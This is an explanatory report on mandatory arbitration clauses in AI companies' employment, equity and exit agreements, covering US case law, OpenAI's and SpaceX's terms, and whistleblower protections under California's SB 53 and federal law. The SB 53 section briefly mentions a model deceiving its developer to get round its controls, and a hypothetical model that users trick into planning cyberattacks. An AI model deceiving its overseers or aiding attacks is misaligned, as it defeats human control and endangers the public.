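# Mandatory arbitration clauses in AI company employment contracts and whether they keep workplace disputes out of public view

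## What is a mandatory arbitration clause, and why do US courts enforce it?

A mandatory arbitration clause is a contract term that requires a worker and an employer to resolve future legal disputes through binding arbitration. The worker must accept it as a condition of the job. Arbitration is a private procedure in which a person the parties choose, often a lawyer or a retired judge, decides the case instead of a judge or jury. Lawyers also call these clauses pre-dispute arbitration agreements, and critics call the practice forced arbitration.

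The clauses are common in American business, and some AI companies use them. People in a dispute at an AI company may know how it tests its systems and which risks it has accepted, so whether the dispute is heard in open court or in private can matter to people outside the company.

### How a claim runs in court and in arbitration

An engineer who says her employer fired her for reporting a safety problem is making a retaliation claim. In such a claim, a worker alleges that an employer punished them for reporting wrongdoing or danger, or for using a legal right.

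In court, the employee's lawyer files a complaint, which sets out the facts she alleges and the laws she says the employer broke. Anyone can normally read it. Some statutes require her to go to a government agency first. The employer answers the complaint or asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence in discovery, where each can demand internal documents and emails, put written questions to the other, and examine witnesses under oath. The employer will often then ask the judge to rule without a trial, arguing that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. If the judge refuses, a jury hears the witnesses in open court and gives a verdict. The loser can appeal, and the appeal judges decide for themselves whether the trial judge got the law right. Most cases settle at some point during this process, but by then the complaint, and often some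 of the evidence, is in the court's file.

Now suppose she signed an arbitration clause. She can still file the complaint, but the employer will probably respond with a motion to compel arbitration, a request that the court halt the lawsuit and send the dispute to an arbitrator. The judge then decides whether a valid agreement exists and whether it covers the dispute. If the contract also has a delegation clause, the arbitrator decides most of those questions instead.

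She may instead skip the court and file a demand for arbitration, which states her claim, with a private provider such as the American Arbitration Association. The demand does not appear on a public docket. The two sides pick an arbitrator, typically by striking names from a list the provider sends them. The arbitrator decides how much evidence they must exchange, usually less than a court would order, and hears the witnesses in a conference room or by video, without a jury or an audience. Courtroom rules of evidence do not bind the arbitrator, which the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane Corp.* (1991), called an important counterweight to the more limited exchange of evidence. The arbitrator then issues a final decision, called an award, which a court can turn into an enforceable judgment.

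Neither side can appeal an arbitrator's decision in the ordinary sense. A court can set an award aside for corruption, fraud, evident bias or serious procedural misconduct, or because the arbitrator exceeded the powers given by the agreement, but not for an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts. If the arbitrator misreads the whistleblower statute and the engineer loses, she almost certainly can't get the decision overturned. The company runs the same risk.

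### What the clause leaves to other terms

An arbitration clause determines where a worker's legal claim is heard. The worker keeps the whole claim, and the clause does not by itself forbid her to tell a reporter that she was fired, or why. Other terms can restrict what she says. A non-disclosure term is a promise not to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company. In a general release, often signed on leaving in return for severance pay, the worker gives up existing legal claims altogether, so she may have nothing left to arbitrate.

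People often confuse these terms because companies tend to present them in the same stack of papers. The arbitration agreement can also contain its own secrecy term. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg (2018), dissenting in *Epic Systems Corporation v. Jacob Lewis*, observed that such agreements often require the parties to keep outcomes confidential, or bar arbitrators from treating earlier cases as precedent. A company could drop these additions and keep the arbitration clause.

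The clause also does not bind the government. In *Gilmer*, the justices noted that a worker who must arbitrate can still file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, and that the agency can still bring its own case.

### How the clauses came to bind employees

Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) in 1925 because American courts, following English practice, routinely refused to enforce agreements to arbitrate. Courts were backlogged, and merchants wanted a quick, cheap way to settle commercial disputes. A committee of the American Bar Association drafted the bill. The Act's core provision, section 2, *Validity, irrevocability, and enforcement of agreements to arbitrate* (2023), makes a written arbitration agreement in a contract "involving commerce" "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds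 that would undo any contract. This exception, called the saving clause, lets a worker raise defences such as fraud, duress and unconscionability, which covers terms that are both imposed unfairly and unfairly one-sided. Since 2022 the section has also allowed a separate exception for sexual harassment and assault cases. Other statutes keep certain whistleblower claims out of arbitration.

Few people in the 1920s expected the Federal Arbitration Act to cover employment contracts. The chairman of the drafting committee told senators in 1923 that the bill was not meant to deal with labour disputes. Unions worried anyway, and Congress added section 1, which excludes the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". The main legal dispute became which workers that last phrase covers.

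A brokerage firm dismissed Robert Gilmer, a manager, when he was 62, and he sued for age discrimination. His job had required him to register with the New York Stock Exchange, and the registration form contained a promise to arbitrate. In *Gilmer* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that he had to arbitrate his claim. The majority reasoned that a person who agrees to arbitrate a statutory claim keeps the right and changes only the forum. Courts must therefore enforce the agreement unless the worker can show that Congress meant to guarantee the right to sue in court.

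Gilmer had objected that arbitrators often write no opinions, which would leave the public ignorant of employers' discriminatory policies. The Court answered in part that the exchange's rules required written awards and made them available to the public. The FAA has no such requirement, so that answer does not apply to an employer whose arbitration rules also lack one.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought section 1 excluded employment disputes from the Act entirely. He also argued that discrimination law depends on broad court orders protecting whole groups of workers, which arbitrators generally do not issue. The majority did not decide the section 1 question because the promise to arbitrate was in a contract with the exchanges, not with the employer.

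**Circuit City (2001).** Ten years later, the U.S. Supreme Court could no longer avoid the question. Saint Clair Adams had signed a job application containing an arbitration clause, worked as a sales counselor at a Circuit City electronics store in California, and later sued for discrimination. The Court held, five to four, that section 1 exempts only transportation workers. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that if the closing phrase covered everybody, Congress would have had no need to mention seamen and railroad employees. Justice David Souter found it odd that Congress would exempt the workers it had the clearest power to regulate in 1925 and cover all the rest. Kennedy answered that seamen and railroad workers already had, or would soon have, their own dispute systems. CBS News reported that Stevens accused the majority of "playing ostrich" to the law's history, including the unions'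 fear that courts would enforce unfair labour contracts.

Adams could still take his claim to court, because after the Supreme Court sent the case back, the federal appeals court in California found the arbitration agreement unconscionable under state law and refused to enforce it. The saving clause can therefore protect workers from some arbitration agreements.

The transportation exemption has since grown. In May 2026 the justices held unanimously that a driver who never crosses a state line can qualify, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Arbitration Act Exemption for Transportation Workers* (2026) explains. But workers must still play a direct part in moving goods across borders, so the exemption doesn't help someone who trains language models.

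The third decision, **Epic Systems (2018)**, concerned class action waivers, which are promises to bring claims only individually. Stephen Morris, a junior accountant at Ernst & Young, said the firm had wrongly denied him and his colleagues overtime pay. He tried to sue on behalf of a nationwide group, but his contract called for separate arbitrations. He argued that the waiver was illegal under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects workers' "concerted activities" for mutual aid, and that illegality is a ground for undoing any contract.

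In *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the saving clause protects only defences that apply to contracts generally. He reasoned that objecting to one-by-one hearings amounts to objecting to arbitration itself, and that the 1935 Act does not mention class procedures. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, replied that suing together is plainly a concerted activity, and that workers will not pursue small claims if each must do so alone. She cited a court's finding that one Ernst & Young employee would probably have had to spend $200,000 to recover $1,867.02 in overtime and an equal sum in damages.

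The waiver probably matters less for a fired AI researcher than it did for Morris, because a retaliation claim is usually about one person and may be worth a great deal. It would matter more if a company had treated dozens of departing employees the same way and they wanted to challenge the practice together.

### How common the clauses are

The standard figures on how common these clauses are come from *The growing use of mandatory arbitration* (2018), by Alexander Colvin, a professor of conflict resolution at Cornell University. The Economic Policy Institute, which published it, is a think tank that campaigns for workers' interests, and Colvin openly criticizes the clauses, but the report explains its survey method in full. Between March and July 2017, his team surveyed managers responsible for hiring at private workplaces with at least 50 employees and got complete answers from 627 of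 them. Of these workplaces, 53.9% had mandatory arbitration, and they employed 56.2% of the non-union workers in the sample. (Union contracts have a separate arbitration system, which unions and management run jointly.) A 1992 survey had found arbitration procedures at 2.1% of companies.

Colvin then applied the 56.2% to all roughly 107 million non-union workers in the private sector, which gives the widely quoted total of 60.1 million. This total is less certain than the percentage because it assumes that mandatory arbitration is as common in workplaces with fewer than 50 people, which the survey left out, as in larger ones.

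No category in the survey isolates AI companies. Some of the breakdowns come near:

| Workplaces surveyed in 2017 | Share with mandatory arbitration |
|---|---|
| All | 53.9% |
| In California | 67.4% |
| In companies with 5,000 or more employees | 67.7% |
| In the information industry | 59.1% |
| Where the typical employee has a college degree | 58.9% |
| In the best-paid quarter, by average wage | 54.1% |

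Workers with high pay and a degree evidently had the clauses too, although the lowest-paid workplaces had them most often, at 64.5%. The survey is now dated, as it predates *Epic Systems*, and Colvin expected a ruling of that kind to lead more employers to adopt the clauses. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described arbitration agreements in employment contracts as widespread, but gave no figure.

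### Is a take-it-or-leave-it term a choice?

At a 1923 hearing, before the Act passed, Senator Walsh complained that many employment contracts were not really voluntary, because the employer states the terms and the worker signs or goes without the job. Ginsburg made the same argument in 2018. She compared the agreements before the Court to "yellow-dog" contracts, in which employers a century ago made workers promise not to join a union.

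Evidence about how workers enter these agreements gives the objection some force. Colvin surveyed managers because workers often do not know or remember that they have agreed to arbitrate. He cites interviews by the scholar Zev Eigen with Circuit City employees, most of whom did not know that they had signed such an agreement or what it meant. At 3.5% of the workplaces in Colvin's own survey, the employer had announced the policy without asking anyone to sign.

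Defenders of these clauses appeal to freedom of contract. Employers write most of the terms of most jobs, and courts enforce those terms whether or not the worker negotiated them. In *Gilmer*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that unequal bargaining power is not enough to defeat an arbitration agreement, though judges should consider well-supported claims of fraud or overwhelming economic pressure. It saw no sign of either in the case of Gilmer, "an experienced businessman". Some legal scholars add that the worker gets in return a forum that is quicker, cheaper and easier to use than a court.

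A senior AI researcher with offers from two rival laboratories is in a position much closer to Gilmer's than to that of Adams, who filled in a form at an electronics store. She can pay a lawyer to read the contract, and a company eager to hire her might strike the clause if she asked. The objection about weak bargaining power therefore hardly applies to her. It applies more to the same company's recruiters, office staff and data labellers.

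Even so, her rival offers give her a choice about arbitration only if the employers differ on it, and in 2017 about two in three Californian workplaces had the clause. She also has to think about the clause before she signs, when she has the most leverage, but people comparing salary, equity and research freedom do not spend long imagining a lawsuit against an employer they are excited to join. If the company gives her a new agreement three years later, with much of her equity still unvested, she is in a poorer position to refuse.

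The worker can give up her own right to a jury trial, but she cannot consent on behalf of outsiders who might have learned something from the trial. Gilmer's lawyers made a similar argument about discrimination, and the justices replied that it applied equally to settlements, which are lawful and also keep plenty from the public. That reply is fair, but a worker who settles knows what happened and may already have filed a public complaint, while one who signs an arbitration clause on her first day cannot know what she might later want to make public.

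## What do AI companies' employment and equity agreements say about arbitration?

Job applicants at OpenAI agree to arbitration by submitting an application, under the company's undated *Arbitration Agreement*. The agreement requires no signature and has no opt-out. It binds applicants OpenAI rejects, and for those it hires, it covers their entire employment and its end. A researcher who waits until she has rival offers to negotiate the clause can still ask OpenAI to release her, but she would be asking to change a contract already in force.

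### What an OpenAI applicant agrees to

OpenAI wrote the agreement to be "as broad as legally permissible". It applies to past, present and future claims connected with the job application, the job or the end of the job. Its examples include claims about whistleblowing, retaliation, health and safety, pay, discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. A claim that OpenAI fired someone for warning about a dangerous model therefore goes to arbitration unless an exception applies. OpenAI must also arbitrate its own covered claims against a worker.

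OpenAI's officers, directors, shareholders and employees can all enforce the clause, so suing a manager personally does not get around it. A court reached a similar result on agency grounds in *Watkins v. Musk*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Paving Path to Move Claims Against CEOs to Arbitration*, the court let Elon Musk use his company's arbitration clause against claims that named him as an individual, because he had acted within the scope of his job.

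The delegation clause gives the arbitrator "exclusive authority" over disputes about the agreement's validity, scope and enforceability. A worker who thinks the contract is unconscionable has to persuade the arbitrator, and a judge will normally hear her objection only if it targets the delegation clause itself. Courts still decide whether the limits on group claims are enforceable, as well as disputes about the Ending Forced Arbitration Act (EFAA), the 2022 statute on sexual harassment and assault cases.

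Each worker must bring her claim alone, and the arbitrator may not combine it with a colleague's. Workers also agree not to join class actions over covered claims and give up any right to be notified of them. If a court strikes down this waiver, the class action goes ahead in court. A separate paragraph deals with California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets a worker sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf. She must arbitrate her own part of such a case first, while the court pauses the part that concerns her colleagues.

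The excluded claims are mostly ones that the law already keeps out of arbitration or handles elsewhere:

- claims for workers' compensation, state disability and unemployment benefits, though not claims of retaliation for seeking them
- claims for benefits under plans that the main federal pensions and benefits statute governs
- retaliation claims that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) keeps out of pre-dispute arbitration
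- certain claims against defence contractors
- sexual harassment and assault disputes, if the worker prefers court
- anything else that a federal statute expressly bars from such agreements

The exclusions useful to a safety researcher are SOX and the last one listed, and how much they help depends on which statute protects her warning. If she combines an excluded claim with a covered one, she still has to arbitrate the covered one as far as the law allows.

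OpenAI's agreement lets workers report to, or file a charge with, any government agency at any point, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Department of Labor and law enforcement. Agencies can investigate, decide claims and award remedies even where the agreement would otherwise cover the dispute. The agreement also lets workers talk about claims of discrimination, harassment, retaliation or sexual abuse, and it has no clause requiring the parties to keep an arbitration secret.

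### A fired researcher's case, from demand to award

Suppose OpenAI fires a safety researcher two weeks after she warns her managers in writing that a model is not ready for release. She believes she was fired because of the warning. She hasn't signed any exit papers, and no exclusion applies to her claim.

To begin, she must send a written demand for arbitration to OpenAI's San Francisco office and to a dedicated email address. The demand must identify her claims, the facts behind them and the remedy she wants. She has the same deadline the law would have given her to sue in court, and the arbitrator decides any dispute over whether the demand was late. The day she sends it is day 0.

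A 30-day cooling-off period follows, during which either side can insist on an informal settlement conference by telephone or video. The researcher and a representative of OpenAI must both take part personally, and lawyers may join them. If nobody asks for a conference and the dispute is still unresolved, the two sides start choosing an arbitrator on day 30. If OpenAI asks for a conference and it takes place on day 40, they start 30 days later, on day 70. If the researcher skips this stage, a court can block the arbitration, and the arbitration provider must refuse or close the case.

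If she had reason to think OpenAI was about to cancel her equity before the arbitrator could rule, she could ask a court for a temporary order, on the ground that a later award would otherwise be worthless. The court would consider the merits only as far as needed to decide that request, and the arbitrator would still make the final decision.

The two sides first try to agree on an arbitrator informally, then exchange lists of at least five names each. Candidates must be retired judges or experienced employment lawyers. If they still can't agree, the case goes to JAMS, a private arbitration provider, which sends both sides the same seven names. Each side has ten calendar days to strike names. If several remain, the two sides take turns striking, and a coin toss decides who starts. If none remain, JAMS sends another seven. If there is a conference, the researcher is unlikely to have an arbitrator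 before about day 80.

Under OpenAI's agreement, an employee's share of the arbitration filing fee can't exceed what a court would charge, and OpenAI pays the rest, including the arbitrator's fees. She must pay her own lawyer unless she wins on a claim for which the law lets the winner recover legal fees.

The strictest limits are on gathering evidence. Each side may take depositions, meaning questioning under oath before the hearing, from three fact witnesses and from any expert the other side names. Each may also send the other ten interrogatories, or written questions, and request documents, with no stated cap on the number. Federal court rules set default limits of ten depositions a side and 25 interrogatories. The researcher might use her three fact-witness depositions on the manager who fired her, the executive who approved the release and someone from human resources. She would then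 need OpenAI's agreement or the arbitrator's permission to depose the engineers who tested the model.

These limits apply equally to both sides, but they put the researcher at a greater disadvantage. A retaliation case depends on why the employer acted, and most of the people who know work for the employer. OpenAI's lawyers can interview them at any time, while the researcher may have to choose which of them to question before she knows what each remembers. The document requests reduce this disadvantage considerably, since emails about her warning may show more than a prepared witness would disclose. Much depends on how readily the arbitrator grants extra discovery, which the agreement allows when a party needs it to have an adequate chance to present material evidence.

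OpenAI can then ask the arbitrator to dismiss the claim or to rule without a hearing, under the standards a federal court would use. If the claim proceeds, the hearing takes place in San Francisco unless the parties agree on another place or the law requires one. The agreement sets no deadline for the hearing or the decision. The arbitrator can grant any remedy the law would allow her as an individual, and must explain the factual and legal basis for the award in a written opinion, which the Federal Arbitration Act does not require.

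Suppose an arbitrator finds that OpenAI punished an employee for a warning she signed, and a colleague who co-signed it later brings his own case. Under OpenAI's agreement, her award has "no preclusive effect" in a dispute with any other employee, so OpenAI can contest the same facts again and he has to prove them himself. In court, a worker can sometimes hold an employer to a point it has already lost. The term also protects him, because he could start over if she had lost. But OpenAI takes part in every case and learns from each, while he may never have seen her evidence.

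### What the other companies require

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, signed a merger agreement with xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, on 31 January 2026 (*Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization*, 2026). SpaceX requires all employees to sign an arbitration agreement as a condition of the job, according to the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Remand; and Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration* (2024). Joel Soileau, the plaintiff in that case, worked at SpaceX's site in Cape Canaveral, Florida. He signed the agreement electronically in June 2022 and lost his job in May 2023. He later sued without a lawyer for at least $7.67 million, alleging that SpaceX had obstructed a state investigation by misreporting where he worked. The judge sent the claim to arbitration.

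SpaceX's contract differs from OpenAI's in at least two ways. It calls for "final, binding, and confidential arbitration". It also lets workers complain to a government agency but has them agree that they cannot obtain money from the proceeding, whereas OpenAI's applicant agreement leaves agencies free to award remedies. The second term appears in the March 2024 *Complaint and Notice of Hearing* from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to act together. The NLRB alleged that SpaceX imposed the agreement nationwide, and that its severance agreements barred departing workers from disparaging the company or helping colleagues with claims against it, unless a subpoena or court order compelled them. It considered these terms unlawfully coercive. No judge ruled on the allegations, because the agency dropped the case in December 2025, as Bloomberg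 Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk's SpaceX* reports.

The clause has not kept every SpaceX case private. In November 2026 a federal appeals court let eight former employees stay in court because their dispute relates to alleged sexual harassment, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The court order describes only employees, but SpaceX's *Amended and Restated 2024 Equity Incentive Plan* requires consultants who accept SpaceX stock to arbitrate disputes about it.

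The evidence doesn't settle whether xAI's employment agreements include an arbitration clause. xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in August 2025 for breach of his confidentiality agreement and theft of trade secrets, and its *Complaint* (2025) demanded a jury trial. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that another former engineer, Devin Kim, sued xAI in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety. Both lawsuits are possible even if the agreements include an arbitration clause. A company with a clause can still ask a court for urgent orders, or sue there and hope the worker doesn't object, and Kim could file his complaint whether or not he had signed one.

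X (formerly Twitter), which xAI bought in 2025, used arbitration agreements. In January 2023, it won a ruling that required only the workers who had signed one to bring their grievances individually in closed hearings instead of through a class action (Fortune, 2023).

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026) that has no arbitration clause. It lets either side seek "extraordinary relief in court" for a breach and applies the law of the state where the contractor lives. A separate statement of work forms part of the contract and could add other terms. The agreement doesn't show what Anthropic's employees sign, since companies often use different contracts for employees and contractors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, may include the company's stock plans as exhibits.

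The best-known example at Meta involves the severance agreement of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical book about the company. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recounts her case. In March 2025, an emergency arbitrator ordered her not to disparage Meta. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke the order, and Meta answered that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Her agreement evidently provided for arbitration, but she left in 2017, and one person's severance terms don't establish what Meta's AI researchers sign today.

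In the table, an entry under "not publicly known or not established" is not evidence that the company lacks an arbitration clause.

| Company | What the evidence establishes | Evidence and date | Not publicly known or not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Applicants and employees must arbitrate | OpenAI, undated | Contractors' terms |
| SpaceX | All employees must arbitrate | US District Court for the Central District of California, December 2024 | Consultants' terms, apart from stock disputes |
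| xAI | Nothing either way; it has sued, and a worker has sued it, in open court | xAI, August 2025; Bloomberg Government, June 2026 | Employees' and contractors' terms |
| X | Workers who had signed an agreement had to arbitrate individually | Fortune, on a ruling of January 2023 | What new employees and contractors sign |
| Anthropic | Standard contractor terms contain no arbitration clause | Anthropic, February 2026 | Employees' and equity terms |
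| Meta | An arbitrator enforced one former director's severance terms | Order of March 2025 | Current employees' and contractors' terms |
| Google | It stopped requiring employees to arbitrate | Company policy, 2019 | Contractors' terms |
| Microsoft | – | – | Employees' and contractors' terms |
| Scale AI | – | – | Employees' and contractors' terms |

### Stock plans and the pressure to settle

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. Workers usually earn it over several years, a process known as vesting. Equity comes with its own contracts, which can contain dispute terms that aren't in the worker's employment agreement.

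SpaceX makes arbitration a condition of taking part in its stock plan. Any claim against the company or its affiliates that relates to the plan goes to arbitration on the terms of the employee arbitration agreement, which all SpaceX employees have signed. It is less clear which terms would apply to a consultant, or to someone at xAI who receives SpaceX stock without having signed SpaceX's agreement.

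A worker who exercises her stock options may also have to arbitrate claims she brings as a shareholder. SpaceX's bylaws impose arbitration requirements on shareholders' legal claims, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). An engineer with shares who thinks the company misled investors about a product's safety might therefore have to arbitrate that claim, even though it isn't an employment claim.

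Equity agreements can also allow disputes to go to court. Leslie Berland, Twitter's former chief marketing officer, signed a dispute resolution agreement with an arbitration clause and later signed stock award agreements that named a court for disputes. In July 2025 a federal judge in California held that the later documents controlled and refused to send her contract claims to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, X Corp. Can’t Make Ex-Twitter Officer Arbitrate Claims* (2025). OpenAI's applicant agreement guards against this with a delegation clause that extends to future agreements between the same parties, so an arbitrator would decide which document prevails unless a later amendment expressly limits the clause.

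Equity puts pressure on a worker to keep quiet or settle, whether her dispute goes to arbitration or court. Under SpaceX's plan, as at most companies, a worker who leaves generally loses her unvested equity, which gives her a reason to keep quiet while she still has the job. The plan normally gives a departing worker 60 days to exercise vested stock options, which means paying a fixed price to turn them into shares. Someone with 10,000 options at $40 each needs $400,000, plus any tax, within two months of losing her salary. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, she may be able to sell some of them to cover the cost. At a private company there may be no buyer, and a quick settlement that extends the deadline can be worth more to her than a good chance of winning a year later.

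Dismissal for "cause" is harsher because it normally ends all her options the same day, even the vested ones. SpaceX decides in its sole discretion whether cause exists, and the definition includes unauthorised disclosure of confidential information and wilful disregard of any company policy. An engineer who gave a worrying test report to an outside expert could fall under both. She could dispute the decision in arbitration, but the plan also bars review of the board's good-faith determinations, so she would probably have to show bad faith. If SpaceX offered to restore half her options in exchange for dropping her claims, many lawyers would advise her to consider it seriously.

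### OpenAI's exit papers in 2024

OpenAI once required departing workers to give up their claims to keep their vested equity. Staff held an indirect stake in OpenAI through units in Aestas Management Company. According to the exit letter and general release that OpenAI (2024) gave departing workers, the unit grant agreements required a worker who left to sign a release within 60 days to keep units she had already earned. The release lapsed if she did not sign it within seven days.

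By signing, she gave up every claim against OpenAI that the law allowed her to waive, whether she knew of it or not. These expressly included claims of whistleblowing, retaliation and wrongful termination. She also promised to keep the terms of the release confidential and not to make disparaging statements to third parties in a manner calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. She could still file a charge with an agency or give it information, but she waived any money from OpenAI that might result.

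In return for signing, she kept her vested units, and OpenAI promised her nothing else. Suppose a worker had $1.7 million in vested units and a retaliation claim worth $500,000. Even if she were certain to win, refusing to sign would risk more than three times what she could gain. Signing away the claim hides a dispute more thoroughly than arbitration does.

The release also had an arbitration clause, with worse terms than the one in the applicant agreement. It sent disputes about the release and the claims in it to JAMS in San Francisco, with each side paying half the costs and the loser normally paying the winner's legal fees. It also took priority over any other arbitration agreement between the parties. If OpenAI accused a former researcher of disparagement, she could have to defend her equity in a private hearing and pay half the arbitrator's fees.

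Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign. His equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers. He mentioned his refusal online in May 2024. On 17 May, Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the exit papers in Vox, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking back equity. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them.

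OpenAI then told current and former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It promised to remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers, and to release former employees from the ones they had already signed unless those terms bound both sides. By AIWI's count, five people have publicly confirmed their release, out of possibly more than 500 who signed. OpenAI may never have taken anyone's units, but the threat in the contract was enough to get almost everybody to sign.

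In July 2024, lawyers for unnamed whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to Legal Dive, they alleged that the agreements discouraged people from going to regulators and made them give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The published release does not entirely match the lawyers' description, because it lets workers speak to agencies, though it also contains a broad waiver of money from agency proceedings. The lawyers may have been describing other versions. The SEC has announced no action.

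None of OpenAI's reported promises mentioned arbitration or the release of whistleblowing and retaliation claims. The company may have changed those paragraphs since, but it did not publicly commit to doing so. Its promise about vested units removed the only thing the release had offered in exchange, so a departing researcher now has little reason to sign unless OpenAI adds severance pay or some other benefit. If she doesn't sign, she keeps her retaliation claim, but she generally has to take it to arbitration if she was hired under the applicant agreement.

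## Which retaliation and safety claims can still go to court?

A clause as broad as OpenAI's covers almost every claim a worker can bring, except the few kinds that Congress has exempted from the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA). States have much less power to exempt claims, because the FAA overrides state laws that treat arbitration agreements worse than other contracts. Whether a fired researcher can take her case to court therefore depends on which law protected her warning, and most laws written to address AI safety are state laws.

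Bullock and Arnold (2025) give a useful test case in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*. An AI company's routine safety evaluation finds that users can trick its new model into planning and carrying out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Because the company is in a hurry to match its rivals, it adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to bypass, and it publicly misstates the test results. An employee confidentially reports the real results to a government agency, and the company fires her.

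Bullock and Arnold, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, doubted in June 2025 that she would have any legal recourse. California has since passed a law that helps some people in her position. The table lists the main claims open to her and her colleagues, assuming they signed an ordinary arbitration clause with no defects.

| Legal basis | What it protects | Can the clause send the claim to arbitration? |
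|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Reports of suspected lawbreaking | Yes |
| Wrongful discharge in violation of public policy | Conduct that a policy set out in law protects | Yes |
| SB 53, California's frontier AI law | Reports by safety staff of catastrophic risk or breaches of the law | Probably |
| Federal contractor whistleblower law | Reports of serious public danger or of misconduct in federal contracts | Yes, according to one federal appeals court |
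| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) | Reports of listed frauds and securities violations at public companies | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Reports of securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Yes, according to two federal appeals courts |
| Ending Forced Arbitration Act (EFAA) | Sexual harassment and assault cases, including related retaliation | No, if the worker prefers court |
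| An agency's own enforcement case | Whatever the agency has power to enforce | No |

### Safety warnings under California law

Section 1102.5 is California's general whistleblower law, and Bullock and Arnold called it the most important protection that staff at frontier AI companies had. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, to her superiors, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. She doesn't have to be right, but she must believe, with reasonable cause, that somebody broke a law. In the test case, the false public statements may well have broken one, but releasing a dangerous model might not have if the company had described it honestly.

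Her lawyer would usually add a claim for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, which California courts created. It lets her seek damages for distress and, in a serious case, punitive damages. The policy must come from a constitution, statute or regulation, so this claim has much the same gap. Neither claim is exempt from arbitration.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, fills part of the gap. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not cover contractors or most engineers. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases the risk of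 catastrophe.

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. She can make the report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, her manager, or a covered colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The Act doesn't protect a report to a journalist.

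The Act sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, well short of $1 billion. The employee would therefore have to argue that crippled infrastructure could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and show that the attack was of a kind the Act lists.

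If she meets that threshold, SB 53 gives her a strong claim. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. A court can award her legal fees and issue an order protecting her while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

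The Act also helps employees outside its definition. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores those duties now breaks state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation, whatever their job.

SB 53 does not mention arbitration. It forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, but an arbitration clause leaves her free to report and governs only where she brings her claim if the company punishes her. Her lawyer would probably fail if he argued that the legislature intended such claims to be heard in court because the Act refers to what "the court" may award. The U.S. Supreme Court has held that claims under many statutes that refer to courts can be arbitrated, and a state law that did guarantee a court hearing would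 conflict with the FAA.

Some AI companies also sell to the US government, and a federal law for contractors' employees comes closer to protecting a plain safety warning. It covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", with no dollar threshold, if the employee makes them to a suitable recipient, such as an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. Under the law, no agreement can waive the employee's rights, but in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that a worker can still be required to arbitrate the claim. Like the *Gilmer* majority, the judges reasoned that arbitration changes the forum and leaves the right itself intact.

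### Reports of fraud

Congress was more explicit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act added a provision to SOX, now 18 U.S.C. 1514A(e), that makes a pre-dispute arbitration agreement unenforceable if it "requires arbitration of a dispute arising under this section". A worker with a SOX retaliation claim can therefore refuse to arbitrate it, even if she signed such an agreement when she was hired.

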